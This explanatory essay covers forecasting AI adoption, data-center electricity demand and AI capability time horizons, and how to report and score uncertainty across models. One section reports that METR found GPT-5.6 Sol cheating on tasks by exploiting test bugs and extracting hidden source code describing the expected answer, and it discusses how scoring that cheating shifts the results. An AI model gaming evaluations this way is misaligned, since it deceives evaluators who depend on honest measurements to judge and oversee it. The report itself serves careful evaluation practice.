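The Census series goes back to September 2023, when 3.7% of firms said they used AI. By late 2025 the figure was about 10% (Tabarrok, 2026, *AI and Employment*). Until November 2025, the bureau asked about AI "in producing goods or services." It then began to ask about AI "in any of its business functions," which includes uses such as drafting emails, and the share jumped to about 18%.

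The share grew about 61% a year under the old question and about 49% a year under the new one. A forecaster who ignores the change in question and measures from 3.7% in September 2023 to 24.6% in October 2026 will get 86% a year, which overstates the growth.

Multiplying the old figures by a constant does not make them comparable with the new ones, because the new wording affected industries differently. Allen reports that it raised measured adoption by 47% in professional services and by 159% in manufacturing. The right multiplier would depend on which kinds of firms had adopted AI at the time.

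The old data are still useful for questions about timing. In *Business AI adoption accelerated before the survey changed*, Poleg fitted two connected lines to responses to the old question only and found that growth rose from 1.2 to 4.4 percentage points a year around August 2024. Poleg calls the breakpoint exploratory because its date was estimated from the data.

The bureau changed the question again on October 19, 2026, after a presidential order on terminology. It now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)." In the first round with the new wording, the share saying yes fell from 24.6% to 24.2%, while the share answering "do not know" rose from 9.6% to 13.9%, according to IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI*. Nobody has established that the new term caused these changes. Among firms that answered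 yes or no, the share saying yes rose from 27.2% to 28.1%. In the next round, 25.0% of all firms said yes, but a careful forecaster would treat October 4 as the end of the comparable series.

### Which share of what

Other surveys give much higher levels of adoption, partly because they count something else.

| Measure | Date | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that used AI, each firm counted equally | End of 2025 | 18% |
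| The same, weighted by employment | Nov 2025 – Jan 2026 | 32% |
| Workers who use generative AI at work | November 2025 | 41% |
| Workers at firms that use AI, according to executives | November 2025 | 78% |

A growth rate from one row cannot be applied to another, because the share in the first row could still more than quintuple before reaching 100%, while the share in the last row could grow by less than a third. Allen attributes most of the difference to sampling, because large firms are rare but employ most people. Executives may also feel pressure to report that their firms use AI.

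Spending data give yet another estimate of adoption. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses paid for an AI product or service in September 2026. The data come from customers of Ramp, a corporate-card company, and these customers may not be representative of American firms.

None of these measures shows how much each user does with AI. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries. They found that 69% of firms used AI, but the executives themselves averaged only 1.5 hours of use a week. Computing use can therefore keep growing long after the share of firms using AI has leveled off.

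### Electricity as a product of two factors

Electricity use follows from an identity:

electricity = computing work × energy per unit of work

If computing work doubles while the energy used per unit of work halves, electricity use stays the same. A forecaster who projects the growth in computing work but not the gains in efficiency will overestimate electricity use, as some have before.

In May 1999, Peter Huber and Mark Mills claimed in the Forbes article *Dig More Coal, the PCs Are Coming* that the internet used about 8% of US electricity and all computing about 13%. They thought it reasonable to project that the digital economy would use half the grid's electricity within a decade. Jonathan Koomey and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory went through the internet estimate device by device and found it about eight times too high. In 2001, researchers at the laboratory made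 a fuller count and estimated that all office and network equipment used about 2% of US electricity, or 74 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year, where 1 TWh is a billion kilowatt-hours.

Huber and Mills had the starting level wrong, so their forecast would have been wrong even with a perfect growth rate. They were right that demand for computing would rise sharply. Koomey estimated that the electricity used by the world's data centers doubled between 2000 and 2005 and grew by another 56% by 2010.

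Global data center electricity use then nearly stopped growing. Masanet, Shehabi and colleagues (2020), in *Recalibrating global data center energy-use estimates*, put the total for 2018 at 205 TWh, only 6% above 2010. Over the same eight years, the number of computing workloads that data centers ran increased by 550%, so energy per workload fell by about 20% a year.

Servers and storage became more efficient, and software let several workloads share a machine that would otherwise have been mostly idle. Companies also moved work from small server rooms to large cloud data centers, which use far less energy for cooling. Masanet and colleagues thought such gains could offset the energy needed for one more doubling of computing work, but were less sure what would happen after that.

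### Current figures and scenarios

The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates that data centers used 415 TWh in 2024, about 1.5% of the world's electricity, and 485 TWh in 2025. These figures cover all data centers, not only those that run AI. Their electricity use grew by 17% in a single year, after barely growing in the 2010s.

| Forecast for 2030 | TWh |
|---|---|
| Same yearly increase as in 2025 | 835 |
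| IEA base case | 945 |
| Same growth rate as in 2025 | 1,060 |

The base case comes from the IEA's *Energy and AI* (2025), published before the 2025 total was known. The base case lies between the two simple extrapolations. These are still fairly close after five years because 17% annual growth is slow compared with growth in AI computing.

The IEA's scenarios spread out further by 2035. The base case is about 1,200 TWh. Faster adoption of AI with fewer bottlenecks would raise that to about 1,700 TWh, and slower adoption with more bottlenecks would lower it to about 700 TWh. If demand for AI stayed strong but hardware and software were more efficient, the total would be about 970 TWh.

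The *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Shehabi et al., 2024), from Lawrence Berkeley, estimates that US data centers used 58 TWh in 2014 and 176 TWh in 2023, when they accounted for 4.4% of the country's electricity use. It gives a range of 325 to 580 TWh for 2028, which implies growth of 13% to 27% a year from 2023. The top of the range is 1.8 times the bottom after only five years.

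### What separates the scenarios

Researchers build such ranges from the equipment upward instead of extending past totals. For AI chips, the calculation is roughly

electricity = number of chips × power per chip × average load × overhead × hours

Suppose a million chips each need 1.2 kilowatts at full power, including their share of the server's power, and run at an average of 60% of that. If cooling and other overhead add 20%, they use about 7.6 TWh a year. At an average of 80% of full power, they would use 10.1 TWh.

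The number of chips depends mainly on manufacturing. The Berkeley range reflects different assumptions about how many AI servers are shipped, how heavily operators use them and how they cool them. Shipments are easier to forecast a year or two ahead than five, because the factories for near-term production already exist and the orders have already been placed.

Higher utilization can raise or lower electricity use. Ordinary servers draw considerable power even when idle, so putting more work on fewer machines saves energy, as it did in the 2010s. But for a fixed number of AI chips, heavier use consumes more electricity.

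Grid connections can limit data centers' total electricity use, however high demand is. The IEA estimated that about a fifth of planned data-center projects were at risk of delay because of grid constraints. Local opposition has also disrupted dozens of American projects. Requests to utilities are a poor guide to future demand, because a developer may apply in several places and build in only one.

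How more efficient chips affect electricity use depends on whether developers are limited by the supply of chips or of power. If they can get only a fixed number of chips, more efficient ones reduce electricity use. If they have plenty of chips but a fixed supply of power, more efficient ones let them do more computing with the same electricity.

### Whether efficiency still offsets growth

There is good evidence that AI is rapidly becoming more energy-efficient. Google reported in August 2025 that the energy used for a typical text prompt to its Gemini assistant had fallen 33-fold in a year, to 0.24 watt-hours. The gains came from better software, smaller models and better chips. If the number of prompts had also grown 33-fold, their total energy use would have stayed roughly the same.

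But the figure covers only the median text prompt, not training, video or long tasks by AI agents. Google's data centers used 27% more electricity in 2024 than in 2023. Cheaper computing encourages people to use more of it, so the two factors in the identity are not independent.

The table compares growth rates to show what has changed since the 2010s. The second row combines Epoch AI's growth rate for the computing power of newly sold AI chips with its estimate that leading chips become about 40% more energy-efficient each year.

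| | Computing, per year | Energy per unit, per year | Electricity, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All data centers, 2010–2018 | × 1.26 | × 0.80 | × 1.01 |
| New AI chips, recent rates | × 2.5 | × 0.71 | × 1.79 |

The rows use different units of computing, so they are only roughly comparable, but energy per unit of computing is falling at least as fast for AI chips as it did for data centers in the 2010s. Computing is growing much faster, so energy per unit would have to fall by 60% a year instead of 29% to keep electricity use flat. Software improvements like Google's could close some of that gap unless developers used the savings for larger models and more use.

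Some earlier savings also cannot be repeated, such as those from moving a company's work out of an inefficient server room. Google's data centers use only about 9% more energy than the computing equipment inside them, so perfect cooling would save at most about 8% of their total energy use.

Efficiency gains make electricity use grow much more slowly than computing power, but they no longer keep total use flat. In the US, for example, data-center electricity use tripled between 2014 and 2023.

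The growth rate in the table's last row, 79% a year, is not a safe forecast either. Epoch AI's estimate for AI computing in July 2026 was tens of gigawatts. Even from 20 gigawatts, growth at that rate would reach about 360 gigawatts by July 2031. Running continuously, that capacity would use about 3,200 TWh a year, nearly twice the IEA's highest scenario for 2035. Either the supply of chips will grow much more slowly than it does now, or the official scenarios are far too low.

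## How to report uncertainty about the choice of model

Readers of a forecast usually see one line, perhaps with a shaded band around it. For AI's electricity use in 2031, a forecaster could draw that line by extending the growth in chip sales or by using official energy scenarios, and the results differ several-fold. Readers who don't know which method the forecaster used can't tell how much the forecast depends on that choice.

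### What a forecaster should state

To check a forecast or combine it with others, a reader needs to know:

- the driver, with its starting level, growth rate and dates
- the response functions the forecaster tried, including the rejected ones
- the unit of the response, and the measure of error behind the fit
- the data window, and any data the forecaster left out
- the range of outcomes within each model
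- the range between the models' central forecasts
- the weight on each model, and the grounds for it
- the observation that would make the forecaster drop each model

Reports can be unclear even about the first item. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, gives two figures for the possible rise in training compute by 2030. The summary of its chapter on capabilities by 2030 gives 125-fold, while the chapter's main text gives roughly 3,000-fold if the current trend continues. Fivefold growth a year produces a 125-fold rise in three years and a 3,125-fold rise in five, so both figures may describe the same trend over different periods. Without the dates, a reader could mistake them for conflicting forecasts of the driver.

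A forecaster who fits a curve to METR's public chart of time horizons should say which AI systems are missing from it. In early September 2026, the newest system on the chart was still Claude Mythos Preview, although METR had tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR publishes only horizons it is confident in, and it warns readers not to treat the chart as a complete record of the most capable systems.

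### METR's three values for GPT-5.6 Sol

GPT-5.6 Sol is missing because its result depended on how METR treated cheating. METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same software setup.

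| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Counting these attempts as failures may understate the model's ability, because it might have solved some of the tasks honestly, while counting them as successes credits it with work it didn't do. Leaving them out removes all the data for several long tasks that would have been especially informative, which is why the interval is so wide.

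The highest value is about 24 times the lowest, a difference of 4.6 doublings, or about 20 months of progress at one doubling every 131 days. Both higher values fall outside the interval for the standard rule. That interval covers variation from the choice of tasks and from chance in the attempts, but not from the choice of scoring rule. A reader who saw only "11.3 hours (5 to 40)" would not know that another rule could change the estimate this much.

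Averaging the three figures would not help. Their geometric mean, about 60 hours, is not the result of any scoring rule. The rules measure different things, so a forecaster should choose the one that fits the purpose and report the results from the others as well.

METR considers none of the three values a robust measurement. It concluded that the model was not far beyond the state of the art, based partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That is a sensible way to assess one model, but because the conclusion relies partly on the trend, it cannot also serve as evidence for the trend.

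### What each format leaves out

Forecasters who have several plausible models can present them in different ways, each with its own blind spot.

| Format | What readers see | What they miss |
|---|---|---|
| One interval from one model | Uncertainty about that model's parameters | Whether another model would give a different answer |
| Fan chart from a weighted mixture | The total range | Which model produced which part of the range |
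| A separate curve for each model | How far the models disagree | How likely each curve is |
| Table of results under every reasonable analysis choice | Which choices matter | Which rows deserve more trust |
| Scenarios without probabilities | How different futures could come about | How likely each future is |

A fan chart shades a set of nested ranges, with the darkest shade in the middle. Readers naturally take the middle for the best guess, which can mislead them when the models' forecasts differ widely. In the earlier illustration of a 12-hour time horizon, one path doubles every seven months and another every four. After two years, with the same allowances for error, their 80% ranges are about 74 to 223 hours and 380 to 1,560 hours. An equal mixture of just these two paths has a median of about 280 hours, which is between the two ranges. The fan would be darkest there, even though both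 models give outcomes near 280 hours a low probability.

Separate curves avoid this problem, but readers may judge how likely an outcome is by how many curves show it. If three of five curves accelerate, acceleration looks more likely than not, even if the forecaster only tried three similar formulas. Drawing each curve as a single line also leaves out the range of outcomes within each model, so each forecast looks more certain than it is.

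A table of every combination of five analysis choices, with two options each, needs 32 entries. Changing one choice at a time keeps the table short but misses interactions between choices. In METR's March 2026 review, for example, correcting for noise in the task lengths brought the estimates from four success curves to within about an hour of one another.

The best format depends partly on how far ahead the forecast goes. A single fan chart loses little information while most of the variance is within the models. In the 12-hour illustration, differences between the paths made up 76% of the variance after a year, so by then a reader needs to see each path's range separately.

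### The OECD's four scenarios

The Safety Report's chapter describes paths to 2030 ranging from a plateau to rapid acceleration, and finds little expert consensus on which is most likely. It illustrates them with four scenarios from the OECD. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) bases these scenarios on published research, expert interviews and trend extrapolation. In the slowest, AI stays at roughly its 2025 level. In the fastest, it matches or surpasses people at most or all cognitive tasks.

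An annex also gives each scenario's growth rule for the time horizon. The next table applies these rules to GPT-5's 50% horizon of 137 minutes in August 2025, with a first doubling time of seven months, and shows when the horizon would reach one month under two definitions of "month."

| Scenario | Growth rule | Working month (167 hours) | Calendar month (730 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Levels off at double the 2025 horizon | Never | Never |
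| Progress slows | Each doubling takes 30% longer than the last | Mid-2033 | Late 2040 |
| Progress continues | Every doubling takes seven months | Early 2029 | Mid-2030 |
| Progress accelerates | Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | Mid-2028 | Start of 2029 |

Hobbs and colleagues stop their curves at one calendar month, or 43,830 minutes. That figure includes nights and weekends, while METR's task lengths are in working time. The difference moves the date for continued progress by about 15 months, so a forecast should state how many hours it counts as a month.

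In the annex, Hobbs and colleagues also call the 10% speedup "relatively arbitrary" and give results for other speedups that the chart of four curves does not show. The fastest scenario's outcome for 2030 would arrive in 2027 if each doubling were 30% faster than the last, in 2034 if it were 3% faster, and in 2037 with no speedup.

Later results for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview have probably already ruled out the stalling curve, which levels off at 274 minutes (4.6 hours). They also count against Ge and colleagues' logistic fit, which has the same figure as its upper estimate of the ceiling. Hobbs and colleagues used information up to October 2025. Their paper appeared in February 2026, the same month METR published the result for Opus 4.6.

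Progress could still continue for a few years and then plateau, as Hobbs and colleagues point out. But a forecaster who keeps the plateau scenario has to give it a new ceiling and say what result would contradict that ceiling. If the forecaster raises the ceiling after every new measurement, no result can count against the scenario.

### Likelihood and confidence

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments, has separate scales for how likely an outcome is and how good the evidence is. On its likelihood scale, "very likely" means a probability of at least 90%, "likely" at least 66% and "unlikely" at most 33%. Its confidence scale runs from "very low" to "very high" and is based on the amount, quality and consistency of the evidence and how far experts agree.

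Forecasters of AI progress often mix up likelihood and confidence. An interval of 5 to 40 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol describes likelihood, assuming that METR's method is right. METR's warning that the number is not robust describes confidence. Someone who copies the interval without the warning reports only the likelihood. The OECD scenarios are all described as "plausible," a word that has no defined level on either scale.

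The IPCC has also used its likelihood scale to allow for errors that its models may share. For its 2013 projections of global temperature, it took the range that contained the middle 90% of model results but called it only "likely," meaning a probability of at least 66%. If the errors follow a bell curve and the probability is exactly 66%, this makes the standard deviation about 1.7 times as large. Experts chose the size of this allowance by judgment. Someone forecasting AI progress could do the same, but would have far less experience with past forecasts to guide the choice.

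### Whether to publish probabilities

Government forecasters often avoid probabilities. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) presents five scenarios without estimating their likelihood. The report argues that AI's future involves deep uncertainty, in which even the range of possible outcomes is unknown, and that more data or calculation cannot resolve this. Precise percentages could therefore give policymakers false confidence and tempt them to ignore the scenario with the lowest probability.

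This is a good argument against false precision, but it understates what data can achieve. The measurements of early 2026 cast serious doubt on the OECD's stalling curve, even though they were not enough to predict the level of AI in 2030.

Readers may also assign their own probabilities when a report leaves them out. Someone who treats the five British scenarios as equally likely gives rapid acceleration a 20% chance. If they instead group those scenarios by whether progress slows, continues or takes off, and weight the three groups equally, the chance becomes 33%. Equal weights on the four OECD scenarios would make it 25%. None of these figures reflects anyone's judgment of how likely rapid acceleration is. When the Government Office for Science built its original set, experts voted for the scenarios that were most diverse and informative, not the most probable.

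The scenario reports still include some judgments of likelihood. The British authors state that AI capabilities will continue to increase and that a few companies will probably keep dominating the market. Hobbs and colleagues asked experts what they expected for 2030, and the answers matched the scenarios in which progress slows or continues, although the experts thought a much wider range of outcomes was possible. These answers are useful evidence about how to weight the scenarios, but the paper's executive summary omits them.

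The weights assigned to scenarios can fully determine the forecast that a specific decision depends on. Suppose a manager asks whether AI will have a time horizon of one working month by the end of 2030. Under the OECD's growth rules, it won't if progress stalls or slows, but it will if progress continues or accelerates, so the probability is the combined weight of those last two scenarios. Without weights, the probability could be anything from 0% to 100%.

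Others can compare probabilities and score them later, but the probabilities may rest on very little evidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a pilot survey about whether AI could soon make six years' worth of progress in two. The median AI forecasting expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%, but neither group could look up how often such things happen. Probabilities from a detailed model can be fragile too, as the corrections to the *AI 2027* forecast showed.

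A forecaster can address both concerns by publishing each model's range separately, followed by the weights and the reasons for them. Readers who disagree with the weights can then pool the probabilities using their own weights, without redoing the models.

Sarma and colleagues also suggest that policymakers would learn more from conditional forecasts, such as how the expected path changes under a different investment policy. Policymakers who are told only that some event has a 20% chance cannot tell whether their actions would change that chance.

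### Plans that work under several models

The physicist who criticized the *AI 2027* model, writing as titotal, declined to offer a competing forecast. The physicist thought precise yearly predictions would make people overconfident, and advised them to choose plans that are "robust to extreme uncertainty" and avoid actions that would be disastrous if their predictions were badly wrong.

*Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* agrees with the advice but argues that it is hard to apply without numbers. Extreme uncertainty could mean an equal chance of human-level AI in each of the next 1,000 years, which is only about 1% per decade. It could also mean giving some weight to AI company leaders who expect it within a few years. These views call for very different plans. Someone deciding whether to attend law school has to assume something about AI progress, and ignoring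 it is also an assumption. The response argues that the alternative to a flawed model is intuition alone, and that a robust plan has to allow for scenarios as fast as *AI 2027*.

An example with invented costs shows how much of a decision can be made without precise weights. Suppose the editors of the AI Incident Database have to plan their capacity for 2028, when they will receive either 680 incidents (the constant-increase projection) or 1,370 (the constant-ratio projection). Capacity costs one unit per incident, and each incident they fail to record costs three units. For a fee of 50 units, they can also reserve the right to add capacity later at 1.5 units per incident.

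| Plan | Cost with 680 incidents | Cost with 1,370 incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity for 700 | 700 | 2,710 |
| Capacity for 1,400 | 1,400 | 1,400 |
| Capacity for 700, with the option to expand | 750 | 1,755 |

The flexible plan is never the cheapest for the outcome that occurs, but it costs at most 355 units more than the cheapest, compared with up to 700 more for the large plan and 1,310 more for the small one. It also has the lowest expected cost whenever the chance of 1,370 incidents is between about 5% and 65%. The editors therefore don't need to know whether the chance is 30% or 50%, but they do need to rule out chances like 1% or 90%. In this case, the critic is right that a good plan doesn't require a precise forecast, though it still requires a rough one, as the forecasters argue.

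An option to expand is only useful if the planner knows when to use it. Sarma and colleagues recommend setting concrete triggers in advance. In one of their examples, planners should reconsider any assumption that advanced AI is far away once an AI system can complete several-week software projects on its own. Planners also have to check that someone can measure whether a trigger has been met. METR could not have confirmed this one with its mid-2026 tasks.

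### A model report for AI incidents

A short published forecast for the AI Incident Database could read as follows.

> This forecast gives the number of AI incidents in each calendar year, as the database lists them 12 months after the year ends. We extend the counts over time because there is no good measure of AI use to base the forecast on. Stanford HAI's counts are 149 for 2023, 233 for 2024 and 362 for 2025, and the last may still rise. We used two curves, a constant yearly increase of 106.5 incidents and a constant yearly ratio of 1.56. Both pass exactly through the first and last counts. For 2024, the constant increase is 22 incidents too high and the constant ratio is less than one too low. We left out a quadratic because it lies between them. The table gives a central forecast and 80% range for each curve, and an 80% range for their mixture. The ranges assume that counts have twice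 the standard deviation of a Poisson count, which is our judgment. We weighted the curves equally because three counts are too few to show which is better. We will drop the constant increase if the 2028 count is above 860, and the constant ratio if it is below 830.
>
> | Year | Constant increase | Constant ratio | Equal mixture |
> |---|---|---|---|
> | 2026 | 470 (380–560) | 560 (440–730) | 400–670 |
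> | 2028 | 680 (530–830) | 1,370 (860–2,190) | 580–1,860 |
> | 2030 | 890 (690–1,100) | 3,300 (1,640–6,750) | 760–5,300 |

The ranges for the two curves overlap in 2026 and 2027 but not in 2028. If the ranges are right, the rule for dropping a curve has less than a 10% chance of rejecting the true one. But the forecaster must wait until the end of 2029 for the final 2028 count, so the rule will do little to improve the forecast for 2030.

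The forecast is informative until about 2028. The mixture implies that editors will have to add about two to five incidents a day that year, which is precise enough for planning staff. By 2030 the range is 2 to 15 a day, and most of that spread comes from the choice of curve. Forecasts for the years after 2028 are still worth publishing as two separate ranges, but readers can learn little more from the combined range than that the count will probably keep rising.

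### Scoring the forecast later

A forecaster has to decide in advance which source will determine the outcome, on what date, and what happens if the source changes. For the incident forecast, the 12-month wait prevents disputes over late additions. A question about METR's highest time horizon would need a rule for cases like GPT-5.6 Sol, for which METR reports several values and endorses none.

Two common scores suit forecasts that assign probabilities to a range of outcomes. The *log score* is the logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to the actual outcome, so a score closer to zero is better. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which Merrill and colleagues used to test language models, measures the forecast's distance from the outcome, here in incidents, so a lower score is better. For a forecast of a single number, the CRPS is the size of the error.

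The next table shows how the model report's forecasts for 2028 score against two possible outcomes. The constant-increase forecast is a bell curve, and the constant-ratio forecast is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale.

| Count in 2028 | Score | Constant increase | Constant ratio | Equal mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | Log score | −5.7 | −8.2 | −6.3 |
| 700 | CRPS | 28 | 470 | 140 |
| 1,400 | Log score | −25 | −7.2 | −7.9 |
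| 1,400 | CRPS | 650 | 120 | 280 |

The mixture never gets the best score, but its log score is at most 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) below the better model's, because it gives every outcome at least half the probability that the better model gave it. The constant-increase model alone would score very badly if the count reached 1,400, because it gives that outcome almost no probability.

The log score severely penalizes forecasts that rule out something that happens, so it is useful for exposing overconfidence about the choice of model. The CRPS depends more on the size of the miss and is easier to explain. It penalizes forecasts that are too high by some factor more than those that are too low by the same factor, but applying it to the logarithm of the count removes this difference.

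A single outcome is weak evidence about a forecasting method, since a poor forecast can be lucky. Sarma and colleagues find that too few questions about advanced AI have been resolved to show whether forecasters are well calibrated. A forecaster can build a track record by publishing the same short report every year, with forecasts for one, two and three years ahead, and scoring each forecast against a simple baseline such as no change from the latest count.
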